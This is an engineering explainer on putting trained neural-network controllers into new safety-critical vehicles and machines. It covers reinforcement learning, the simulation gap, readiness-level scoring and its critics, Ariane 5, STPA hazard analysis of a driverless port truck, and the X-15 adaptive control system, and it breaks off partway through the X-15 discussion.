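# Putting an unproven learned controller into a new vehicle or machine: integration, procurement, testing and disclosure

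## What is being joined, and why the combination needs its own assessment

A learned controller is software that operates a machine and whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or in a simulator, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers have trained such controllers to balance walking robots, to race small drones and, in 2025, to point a satellite. The host system, or host, is the machine that carries the controller and acts on its outputs, such as a car, aircraft, ship, spacecraft or crane. Sometimes a buyer wants to put a learned controller in a host that is also new, where a failure can kill. Each part may come with its own test results, but neither set covers the combination, because the controller was tested in a simulator or a different host, and the host was tested with a different controller.

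### How training produces a controller

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that two German universities launched in January 2025, has flown with a conventional controller and with a learned one. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes both. The conventional controller is a formula that multiplies the satellite's pointing error by 0.00399 and its rate of turn by 0.0149, then commands an opposing torque from the reaction wheels, small flywheels whose acceleration turns the satellite the other way. The formula's only other parts are a correction term and a scaling for one axis. An engineer can read it and say what it will do if the error doubles.

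The learned controller is a neural network, a chain of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function after each. Every second it takes in 39 numbers (pointing error, rates of turn, wheel speeds, magnetic field and so on), passes them through three layers of 64 units and outputs three torque commands. A fully connected network of that shape has about 11,000 adjustable weights, and none of them corresponds to a quantity an engineer would recognise.

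Training set those weights by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. The network acts on a simulated satellite, and a reward function marks the result: high for holding the target within about one degree, lower for approaching it, slightly negative for overshooting, more negative for drifting away. The training program then shifts the weights towards actions that scored better. Formally, it looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns observations into actions, with the highest expected value of

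$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the machine at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The wheel network trained for 500 million steps. At one decision a second, that is almost sixteen years of flight, none of it real. The other common route is imitation: the training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match recorded examples, such as the steering of a human driver.

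An assessor learns very little from reading the code of such a controller. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes three controllers trained at the US Naval Research Laboratory for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies by fan inside the International Space Station. All three had the same network shape, reward function and learning algorithm. One trained on the full range of manoeuvres from the start, while the other two worked up through 22 levels of difficulty. In simulation, at the robot's normal mass, the first reached its goal in 9.8% of trials and the others in 92% and 95%. The difference lies entirely in the weights, and only the training history explains it.

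The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. InnoCube's first learned controller, for example, trained in a simulator that put no limit on how fast the satellite could turn, so the engineers expected that the controller might exceed the limit of 20 degrees a second that applied in orbit. They knew this from the training set-up and could not have learned it from the code.

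*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists neural-network controllers among the components that are hard to verify by mathematical proof. Tools for such proofs exist but scale poorly, and testing and simulation, which scale better, provide no guarantees. Certification is also a problem. Regulators traditionally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, a framework that *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) calls unsuitable for software derived from data.

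### Safety-critical, unproven, and the two envelopes

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or cause major damage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also includes harm to the environment. A component is unproven if it lacks a record of satisfactory operation in the conditions, and on the host, where it will work. So a controller with 10,000 hours of satisfactory operation in one model of truck is unproven in the next model. The new truck may also be unproven, even if its engine and brakes worked well elsewhere.

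The operating envelope is the range of speeds, loads, weather and tasks within which a system is cleared to work. Much of the literature uses "operational design domain" for nearly the same thing. A system with a learned component has two envelopes to compare. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that EASA's draft guidance separates the operational domain of the whole system from the design domain of the learned part.

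The conditions a vehicle is permitted to operate in, its envelope, can differ from those its learned model can handle in more than one way. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's envelope. A rare European sign is inside it but hardly appears in the training images. The model may also have failed to learn a European sign that the images do include. The last two cases are more awkward because the car is still operating within its envelope.

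### Four pairings

The controller and the host can each be proven or new, which gives four combinations. Three of the examples below come from Astrobee and InnoCube. The Avro Arrow, a Canadian interceptor of the 1950s, is the example of a new controller in a new host, though it is older and involves no learning. According to the Canada Aviation and Space Museum, it was among the first aircraft to replace mechanical controls with electrical wires.

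| | Proven host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| **Proven controller** | Astrobee on the space station, flying with NASA's standard controller | InnoCube just after launch, pointing itself with a classical control formula |
| **New controller** | Astrobee on the space station, flying with the learned controller of Stewart and colleagues | The Arrow on its first flight in 1958: new airframe, new kind of control system (conventional, not learned) |

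The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. InnoCube's formula belongs to a family that spacecraft have used for decades, but its two multipliers were new and came from a simulation. Its learned controller first flew on 30 October 2025, when the satellite had been in orbit for nine months, so that flight falls somewhere between the two cells of the bottom row.

There is little public evidence on learned controllers in new hosts. Djebko and colleagues claim the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit, and Stewart and colleagues claim a first for free-flying space robots. Both hosts are small, carried no one, and were already working before the learned controller was added. An earlier attempt, on a European Space Agency satellite, never got its fully learned control loop beyond simulation and ground tests. Learned controllers have a longer record on walking robots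 and racing drones, where usually only the machine is lost in a crash.

Much of the record on dangerous machines therefore comes instead from conventional controllers, which follow a fixed rule that engineers wrote, and adaptive controllers, which change their own settings during operation by a rule that engineers also wrote. These cases are good evidence about hosts that differ from their drawings and about organisations that fail to pass on what they know. They are weak evidence of how a trained network acts on inputs unlike its training data, and an assessor should not rely on them for that.

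### Why new with new is the hard case

Because the host robot, Astrobee, already existed, the team could use NASA's simulator, which ran the same control code as the real robot, an equivalent robot on the ground that floated on air over a granite table, and a standard controller for comparison. The builder of a new host has only drawings, calculations and perhaps some tests of parts, so the controller has to train on a model made from those.

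The difference between such a model and the real machine is the reality gap, or simulation gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference in one controller's score between the two worlds:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Their measure of the first gap, for the dynamics, is

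$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of what happens next after action $a$ in state $s$, and $D$ measures how much the two predictions differ. The subscript on the expectation means that the average runs over states and actions from the real machine. This matters most for a new host that has hardly moved, because there is almost no data to average and nobody can yet show that the gap is small, even if it is.

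The InnoCube satellite's design files were a good guide to its resistance to turning, but not to its magnetism. Its resistance to turning was within 2.5% of the design value, and training had allowed for 15%. But in orbit the satellite behaved as if it carried an unexpectedly strong bar magnet, and the Earth's field twisted it off target. The team worked out the magnet's strength from flight telemetry, which only a satellite already in orbit could have supplied. It was 0.459 A·m² along one axis, more than the 0.35 or so that a single set of on-board electromagnets could cancel. They cancelled what they could and trained the controller on simulations with a random error in the cancellation.

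Varying the simulator at random, called domain randomisation, is the best answer to the worry about inaccurate models. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, provided the controller tolerates the differences. InnoCube's first try in orbit supports this. The learned controller settled within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds, under wheel-speed limits less than a tenth of those in training. Learned controllers can also outperform conventional ones. When 7 kg was taken off Astrobee's 9 kg in simulation, NASA's standard controller oscillated, while the controllers that had trained on varying masses reached the goal. But randomisation covers only the quantities that somebody thought to vary, over the range they thought plausible, and those guesses are least reliable for a new host.

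Two further mechanisms increase the effect of a modest error in the model. A controller in training will exploit whatever scores well, including mistakes in the simulated physics, so a good score in simulation may partly reflect those mistakes. The controller also works in a closed loop, where each action changes the machine's state and therefore the controller's next input. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this loop amplifies any kind of gap between simulation and reality. To diagnose errors in the dynamics, it recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. This test requires hardware, and on a safety-critical host somebody has to decide which commands are safe to send.

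Distribution shift describes the same problem in terms of data: the inputs a system meets in use follow a different statistical distribution from those in training. In one type, covariate shift, the inputs $x$ become more or less common while the right answer $y$ for each stays the same, so $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. A common example is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. Hodge and colleagues list faults in the host among the causes, such as a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, or one module that reports Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit. Such shifts tend to develop gradually as a host ages, but a new host can have them from the first day because the training data describe a machine that was still unfinished. This is not unusual, since engineers build the platform and the learned part in parallel in the development process the review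 describes.

Combining a new controller with a new vehicle or machine also makes faults harder to diagnose. *Bjorn's Corner* in Leeham News points out that when a new aircraft burns more fuel than promised, the cause may be the airframe or the engine, and finding out which takes extra calculations and flights. If one part is already proven, engineers can at least start by checking the other.

### The rule about engines and airframes

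Aircraft designers were wary of pairing a new engine with a new airframe long before learned software existed. The Arrow was to have both, with the Iroquois as its engine. Jim Floyd, the Arrow's chief engineer, called that pairing "a combination avoided if at all possible by every aircraft designer since Icarus" in a 1979 interview that Google Arts & Culture reproduces. Barnaby Wainfan, an aerodynamicist at Northrop Grumman, writes in Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* column that designing an aeroplane that depends on an unproven engine is one of the most common traps in design, and he lists many examples.

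This is only a rule of thumb. Floyd's own company went ahead, and the Arrow's first flight was uneventful, though it used an established American engine because the Iroquois wasn't ready. AIN's *GE Presses the Reset Button On 9X Engine Certification Testing* (2017) reports that GE developed its GE9X engine for the new Boeing 777X and ran more than a year of ground trials before certification testing began. Wainfan himself allows for a newer engine if the designer leaves room to swap in an established one.

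The comparison with controllers holds only in part. A test stand can measure an engine's thrust, weight and fuel consumption without an airframe. A learned controller has no comparable figures, because control can only be judged good or bad for a particular machine. If anything, the caution applies more strongly to controllers, though this is an inference from how they work, not a finding established from accident records.

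### Who does what

Seven jobs recur in these projects.

- The **component supplier** trains the controller and holds the data, the simulator, the reward function and the history of versions.
- The **host builder** designs and makes the machine, and knows its dynamics, its limits and what changed since the drawings.
- The **integrator** connects the two, down to units, timing and sensor formats, and answers for how the pair behaves.
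- The **buyer** says what the machine is for, pays for it, and decides what evidence is enough to accept it.
- The **tester** looks for conditions in which the pair fails. Hodge and colleagues want people independent of the developers to verify the model before anyone deploys it.
- The **regulator** decides whether the system may operate, and within what envelope. EASA suggests that authorities settle early what documents, test evidence and audit access they need.
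- The **operator** runs the machine within that envelope, trains the people around it, and watches for performance that drifts.

One organisation often holds several of these jobs. The University of Würzburg helped to build InnoCube and also trained its learned controller, whereas the Naval Research Laboratory trained a controller for a robot that belonged to NASA. When jobs are combined, information passes between fewer organisations, but the check on the work is less independent. Passing on information matters even for a small satellite. InnoCube's safety limits tightened after it reached orbit and before the first test of the learned controller. The people who had trained the controller needed to know this because they had trained it for wheels that could spin more than ten times as fast.

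## Rating the readiness of each part and each connection

Readiness levels indicate how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. One scale rates each part and another rates each connection between two parts, so an assessor can rate the controller, the host and their connection separately.

### The two scales

The scale for parts is the technology readiness level (TRL), which NASA introduced in the 1970s, according to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar). The scale for connections is the integration readiness level (IRL), which researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology developed in the 2000s. In the table, the TRL column paraphrases the US Defense Department's 2009 definitions, which Popovich lists in *The TRA Tool* (2025). The IRL column paraphrases *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser,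 Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009).

| Level | TRL: evidence about one part | IRL: evidence about one connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report of the basic principles | Choice of a medium that links the two parts |
| 2 | Concept for a use | Some way for the parts to influence each other over that medium |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | A common language, so that each part can interpret the other's data |
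| 4 | Component test in a laboratory | A check that the data received are the data sent |
| 5 | Component test in a relevant environment | Ability of at least one part to start, manage and end the exchange |
| 6 | Prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Translation of data into the form the receiver needs, with units labelled |
| 7 | Prototype demonstration in the operational environment | Proof that the connection meets requirements such as performance and reliability |
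| 8 | Complete system, qualified by test | Demonstration of the whole system in its own environment |
| 9 | Success on real missions | Success of the connection on real missions |

Popovich, a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, says arguments about TRLs in large projects are mostly about levels 4 to 6. At TRL 4, the pieces work together on a laboratory bench, often with improvised hardware. At TRL 5, the equipment around them is reasonably realistic and the test simulates the conditions of use. TRL 6 requires testing a representative prototype in a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulated operational environment.

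A readiness rating depends heavily on what the assessor counts as a "relevant" environment. On the granite table used for Astrobee's ground tests, the robot can slide and turn but cannot rise or tumble. Two assessors applying the definition honestly could disagree about whether the table is a relevant environment for a machine that will fly weightless.

TRL 6 is the usual threshold for starting full development. The Defense Department's 2009 guide cites a law requiring an official to certify that the technology in a major programme has reached TRL 6 before full development starts. NASA recommends TRL 6 before the preliminary design review, and the European Space Agency's 2008 handbook expects 6 or 7 in most cases when a project formally starts. Popovich says that technologies at TRL 6 or above generally escape scrutiny, so suppliers have a reason to claim that level. They can count an earlier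 product as the prototype or choose an easy "relevant environment" for the test. He also warns that stated levels may be too high in sales material and too low in funding requests.

### Programmes that started early

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wants technologies to be mature before development begins, and immature ones to be developed separately so they don't delay the first usable version of the product. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) compares this standard with practice on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that programmes are supposed to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies. Seven of eight programmes now on the route still have immature technologies. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies have made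 only limited progress on them since 2018.

GAO also found that programmes it reviewed were reaching the end of the fast route without anything fit to field. It recommended that the department either require mature technologies at the start or develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed. The findings concern delay rather than accidents, and they cover engines, radars and missiles, so they offer little evidence about learned controllers. They do suggest that starting early is not enough to make a part mature.

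The department's November 2025 acquisition strategy suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could cover only integration. That might be reasonable when the parts are proven, but with an unproven controller it would leave out one of the two main uncertainties, the readiness of the controller itself.

### A version for machine learning

The ordinary technology readiness level (TRL) definitions don't mention data, a serious omission for software that gets its behaviour from data. In *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, Lavin and Renard (2020) proposed a version for machine learning, modelled on spacecraft engineering, which has fixed stages and testing standards. They argued that teams typically rush the development and deployment of learned systems because modern tools make both easy.

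Lavin and a larger group then set out the scale more fully in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). It starts at Level 0, a stage of reading, mathematics and whiteboard work that may involve no data. To leave Level 0, a team must state its principles, hypotheses and research plan, and say how ready its data are. If the data are unsuitable, the team needs a strategy for making them suitable. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) compares this scale with others for algorithms, manufacturing and human factors, and finds that only the machine-learning scale has a level zero. In its summary, a research lead, such as a PhD supervisor, reviews Level 0 work.

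A controller that trains in simulation gets its data from the simulator, so the simulator needs a readiness rating too. A team could demonstrate a prototype well enough for TRL 6 even if no one has compared the simulator with the machine the buyer intends to use. When the host is new, the answer at Level 0 may be that the data describe only a design.

### What a connection has to show

Popovich asks whether a project is ready for integration and test once everything in it has reached TRL 6. The TRL scale isn't enough to decide this, because it rates each part alone. In Sauser and colleagues' example, the Mars Climate Orbiter, engineers had evaluated two technologies independently, but one used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

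On the IRL scale, that connection had not reached level 6, which includes labelling the units. Sauser and colleagues say that many failed integrations never get past IRL 3, because people assume that two parts that can exchange information are fully integrated. IRL 4 requires a mechanism to check that the data arrived intact. IRL 7 requires the integration to meet the system's requirements as well. At IRL 8 the whole system has to run in its own environment, which exposes faults that appear only when the parts interact there. In a later list of lessons from using the method, Sauser wrote that programmes tend to play down integration and therefore overestimate how mature they are.

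The early IRL definitions drew on a model of computer networking, and they suit a data link better than they suit the connection between a controller and a vehicle. A learned controller can receive every reading intact and in the right units, yet still command the wrong torque because it trained on a vehicle with different inertia. Assessing the connection against the levels up to 6 would not reveal this. An assessor should treat the match between the simulated and the real vehicle as part of the controller–vehicle connection, and keep the rating low until somebody has measured that match.

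The definitions of the integration readiness levels (IRLs) have also changed. In the newer version that Popovich lists, IRL 4 means validation in a laboratory, IRL 5 means validation in a relevant environment, and IRL 6 means end-to-end validation in a relevant environment. These definitions are closer to what a controller needs, but because they differ from the earlier ones, "IRL 6" is ambiguous unless the supplier names the edition. Popovich also doubts that one number can describe an interface that spans several domains, such as mechanical, electrical and software.

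### One score for the whole system

Sauser and colleagues combine the two scales into a system readiness level, or SRL. The calculation begins by dividing every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the highest value is 1. Each part gets an IRL of 9 with itself, and an IRL of 0 with any part to which it has no connection. The score of part $i$ is then

$$\text{SRL}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j \frac{\text{IRL}_{ij}}{9}\cdot\frac{\text{TRL}_j}{9}$$

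where $n_i$ is the number of connections that part $i$ has, including the one with itself. The score for the whole system is the plain average of the parts' scores.

Suppose a learned controller has a TRL of 5, a new vehicle 6 and an established flight computer 9. The connection between controller and vehicle is at IRL 3, controller and computer at 6, and vehicle and computer at 7. With the parts in that order, the sums are

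$$\frac{1}{81}\begin{pmatrix}9&3&6\\3&9&7\\6&7&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\\9\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{81}\begin{pmatrix}117\\132\\153\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.44\\1.63\\1.89\end{pmatrix}$$

Every part has three connections, counting the one to itself, so dividing by 3 gives 0.48 for the controller, 0.54 for the vehicle and 0.63 for the computer. The system scores 0.55.

The team could replace the new vehicle with a proven one that has a TRL of 9 and a vehicle–computer IRL of 9. Or it could keep the new vehicle and work on the controller–vehicle connection until its IRL rises from 3 to 7.

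| | New vehicle | Proven vehicle instead | New vehicle, better controller–vehicle connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Vehicle | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Flight computer | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| **System** | **0.55** | **0.68** | **0.61** |
| Lowest TRL, lowest IRL | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 6 |

The proven vehicle gives the higher system score, and part of that gain is real, since a proven vehicle has fewer faults. But the controller's score rises only from 0.48 to 0.52, because its connections are no readier than before. Its connection to the vehicle is still at IRL 3.

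Sauser and colleagues also match scores to phases of a defence project. Scores of 0.40 to 0.59 correspond to technology development, and scores of 0.60 to 0.79 to system development and demonstration. The team would move up a phase by changing the vehicle, without doing any work on the controller. The ranges came from trials of the formula on sample systems, and in 2009 the researchers were still checking them in the field.

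### The quarrel over the arithmetic

TRLs and IRLs are ranks. Level 6 is higher than level 5, but nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, or that level 6 represents twice the readiness of level 3. Kujawski therefore objects in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (2010) that multiplying and averaging such numbers is invalid. Kujawski calls the operations "meaningless" in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013).

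To test the objection on the table above, suppose most of the difficulty lies between levels 3 and 5, so an assessor values levels 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 at 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 instead of dividing each level number by nine as usual. The order of the levels and the test evidence are unchanged, but the option with the proven vehicle now scores 0.69 and the one with the better connection scores 0.76, so the preferred option changes. The definitions of the levels give no reason to prefer either set of values.

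In Kujawski's example, part A is at TRL 9, and parts B and C are at TRL 6. The A–B connection is at IRL 1, which means little more than that somebody has chosen an interface, and the B–C connection is at IRL 7. The system scores 0.52, and nobody could tell from that number that A and B are barely connected. If the designers add a mature connection between A and C, C's score rises from 0.59 to 0.73, although its own TRL is worth only 0.67.

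In *Using a System Maturity Scale to Monitor and Evaluate the Development* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and Magnaye), the developers concede that multiplication is not a valid operation on ranks and that a less mature system may score higher than a more mature one. They defend the method by pointing out that schools average grades, which are also ranks, and find the result useful for following a student's progress. They say that the SRL is likewise suited to tracking one system over time, not to comparing systems. They also advise managers to look at the spread of the parts' scores as well as the total. In their 2009 example, a set of unmanned vehicles and sensors for US Navy ships, the whole system scored 0.76, but one technology with a TRL of 9 scored 0.58 because both its connections were at IRL 5. In an email that Kujawski reproduces, Sauser says that the method has worked well for all of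 the group's customers.

Kujawski replies that schools don't multiply grades, and that a good mark elsewhere shouldn't make up for a critical technology that isn't ready. For safety-critical systems, his argument is stronger. The defence does hold for a narrow use. If the architecture stays the same and no level falls, the score can't fall, whatever values an assessor gives the levels. An increase therefore indicates progress, though its size means nothing. But Sauser and colleagues also recommend the score for choosing between alternative technologies, and the two-vehicle example shows how that can go wrong. There is also little evidence from practice. Sauser (2012), in *System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools*, reports trials with the US Army, the US Navy and two large contractors, and admits that the method had not yet made the assessments less subjective.

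It is safer to report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL as a pair. Kujawski suggests doing this and adding a table that counts the parts and connections at each level. In the worked example, the pair is (5, 3) with either vehicle, and it improves only when the team works on the controller–vehicle connection. In *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (2013), McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues found that tropical algebra, which takes minimums where ordinary algebra adds, has the four properties they wanted from a system score, but they left open whether it would work in practice.

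Minimums have a drawback too, because a system with one connection at IRL 3 gets the same pair as a system with ten. Popovich lists taking the lowest TRL among the methods that oversimplify. So the report to a buyer should name the weakest connection and attach the full table. Kujawski himself says that neither the pair nor the table can be used to predict cost or delay, and that doing so needs a proper risk analysis.

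### Ariane 5: a proven unit on a new rocket

A TRL 9 rating, even a correct one, applies only to the vehicle or machine in which the part was proven. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and motion. Its software was conventional and came from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

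One routine in that software aligned the unit before launch. It kept running briefly after lift-off to meet an Ariane 4 requirement, though it served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed small enough. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

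The programmers had already found seven variables at risk of this type of error, an overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those three had physical limits or a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4, but the specification for the unit on Ariane 5 did not include the new rocket's trajectory, and nobody tested the real unit against a simulation of that trajectory.

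Sauser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which their group applied the IRL to Ariane 5 and the Mars Climate Orbiter and concluded that it would have drawn attention to the immature integration. The scale's developers made that judgement in hindsight, and their own definitions of the levels give a reason to doubt it. The Ariane 5 unit could have passed IRL 7, which requires a connection to meet its specification, because the specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory. Only IRL 8 would clearly have required the missing test, because it calls for a demonstration in the new system's environment.

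Flight 501 is limited evidence about learned controllers. Investigators could trace the fault to an overflow in a single conversion, and a network outside its training range is more likely to keep issuing plausible but wrong commands than to shut down. The flight is still relevant because the part lost its proven status when the host around it changed, even though its code stayed the same. The Ariane programmers had a list of seven variables to reconsider, but there is no such list for a trained network because its assumptions about the host are spread across thousands of weights.

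### Questions to ask about a claimed level

An assessor told that a controller is "at TRL 7" should first ask which version reached that level. For learned software, a version is a particular set of weights. The three Astrobee controllers differed only in their weights, yet they performed so differently that a buyer could not reliably judge one by a TRL assigned to another. The same problem arises after retraining, because it changes the weights.

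The supplier should next name the host machine that carried the controller, describe its mass, actuators and sensors, and list how it differs from the buyer's. If the test was on a different model, the results still count for that model, but the controller's connection to the buyer's vehicle starts again from a low IRL. The supplier should describe the test conditions in the same detail, including speeds, loads, weather, length of the test, and which parts of the environment were simulated.

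The last question is who witnessed the test. Sauser's 2012 report notes that evaluators make the final estimate of maturity, and cites research finding that personal goals and self-centred bias play a large part in how people evaluate things. A supplier's claim is stronger if an engineer from outside the company watched the runs and saw the failure log.

With the answers filled in, "TRL 7" might become "The controller drove the second prototype vehicle at half load for 40 runs on open ground, in winds of up to 8 metres a second. It used the weights of 3 March, which have not changed since. The buyer's engineer was present, and the safety driver took over twice." A buyer who plans to run the vehicle fully loaded in stronger wind can then see which tests are missing.

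## Finding the failures that arise where controller and host meet

Neither a readiness rating nor a conventional failure analysis lists the ways a connection could kill somebody. A conventional failure analysis covers what happens if each part breaks, but a system can fail without any part breaking, as Ariane 5 did.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this sort. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), written with John Thomas, divides the analysis into four steps. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can happen because a command is unsafe in the circumstances, or because a safe command doesn't have its usual effect. Analysts can work from drawings before anyone has built the host.

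### One brake command, step by step

Imagine a new 30-tonne driverless truck that moves containers around a port. A learned controller decides when it brakes.

The analysts first agree which losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked truck. They then name the hazards, which are states of the truck that could lead to those losses. For example, the truck might be closer to a person than its stopping distance, or it might skid or tip over. They turn each hazard into a requirement by stating its opposite, so the first one becomes a requirement that the truck can always stop before it reaches a person.

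Next they draw the control loop. The learned controller sends a command to the truck's brake computer, which opens valves that apply the brakes and slow the truck. Sensors measure the truck's speed, its load and the distance to anything ahead, and the controller uses those readings to choose its next command. The drawing must also show everything else that can work the brakes, in this case a remote operator and the emergency braking system that the host builder fitted.

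In the third step, the analysts take a single command and ask when it would be unsafe. The handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe.

| Problem with the command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | No braking when a person steps out ahead | Too close to stop |
| The controller gives it at a dangerous moment | Full braking on a wet bend with a high load | Skidding or tipping |
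| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts a second late | Too close to stop |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release on a ramp before the truck is at rest | Rolling towards people |

The last step is to find out why any of these might happen, and why a good command might fail to stop the truck. Suppose the controller trained in a simulator where the brakes took $t = 0.1$ seconds to respond and then slowed the truck at $a = 5$ metres per second squared. From a speed $v$, the stopping distance is

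$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In training, the truck could stop from 10 metres a second in 11 metres, so the controller has learned that it can safely start braking 12 metres from a person. The real truck's valves take 0.5 seconds to respond, and with a full load it slows at only 4 metres per second squared. It therefore needs 17.5 metres to stop, and it hits the person at about 24 kilometres an hour. Either difference alone would cause a collision, because the truck needs 13.5 metres with only the weaker braking and 15 metres with only the slower valves. The valves may meet their specification, and the controller is doing what it did successfully in training.

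In STPA, analysts also identify the model of the machine that a controller works from, which Leveson calls its process model. Engineers can often find a conventional controller's process model in its code, for example as a value for the truck's mass or the brake delay. For a trained network, the analysts have to examine the training set-up instead, to find what range of masses, delays and road surfaces the simulator used. They can then vary one quantity at a time and check whether the controller starts braking earlier when it should.

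The method gives no probabilities, so a buyer can't use it to work out which of forty scenarios matters most. It also depends on the drawing, since nobody will examine a connection that the drawing omits.

### Four kinds of cause

The handbook sorts causes by their place in the control loop. An integrator checking a particular host may prefer to sort them into wrong host data, actuator limits and delays, disputed authority, and disabled protections.

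Wrong host data means the figures the controller receives, or trained on, don't match the machine. The truck's load sensor might read empty when the truck is full. A distance sensor might measure from the roof when the controller treats the reading as the distance from the front bumper. The simulator might use the mass of an earlier design.

An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a hydraulic ram, turns a command into movement. Every actuator has limits on how far and how fast it can move, and it takes time to respond. A controller trained without those limits may give commands the host can't carry out, as in the stopping-distance example.

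Disputed authority arises when two controllers can command the same actuator. If the truck's emergency system commands full braking while the learned controller commands none, the brake computer needs a rule for choosing between them. If it follows the latest message, the brakes could switch on and off as commands arrive. Following the stronger command avoids this, but then every false alarm from the emergency system stops the truck.

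Integrators are therefore tempted to resolve a conflict between the controller and the host by switching off one of the conflicting functions, often a protection that came with the host. A protection can also stop working without being switched off if the new controller takes the machine into conditions that the host's builder never planned for. A run-time monitor might make up for the missing protection, but only if someone has noticed that it is missing.

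### The X-15-3 and its gain changer

All four kinds of cause appear in the loss of the X-15-3, a US rocket aircraft that broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Its flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96, was adaptive but not learned. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

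A B-52 carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 then climbed under rocket power, sometimes to more than 350,000 feet, and glided back. At the top there was too little air for the tail surfaces to work, so small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft. On the way down, the tail surfaces regained their effect very quickly. The Air Force chose the X-15 as a severe test of adaptive control because of these changes, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971).

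The MH-96 compared how fast the aircraft was turning with how fast it ought to turn, given the position of the pilot's stick. In simplified form, its correction in pitch (nose up or down) was

$$\delta = K(q_{\text{model}} - q)$$

where $\delta$ is the extra movement of the tail, $q_{\text{model}}$ the intended rate of pitch, $q$ the measured rate, and $K$ the gain, which sets how strongly the system responds to an error. In thin air a degree of tail movement does little, so the gain should be high. In dense air the same gain makes the aircraft over-correct, first one way and then the other.

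The designers wanted the gain to stay just below the point where this oscillation begins, known as the critical gain. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how the gain changer did this. A filter picked out oscillations at the frequency where instability would first appear. A circuit converted their size into a steady voltage and compared it with a fixed reference. In the notation of Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the result was

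$$y = |G_f(s)\,\delta_{\text{ad}}| - k_{\text{set}}$$

where $G_f$ is the filter, $\delta_{\text{ad}}$ the controller's output and $k_{\text{set}}$ the reference. If $y$ was positive, the oscillation was too large and the gain came down. If it was negative, the gain went up.

This rule could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some oscillation at the filter's frequency, so they could push the gain down when the aircraft was stable. A large, slow signal drove the electronics to their limit and hid the oscillation that the filter was meant to detect, so the gain rose past the critical value.

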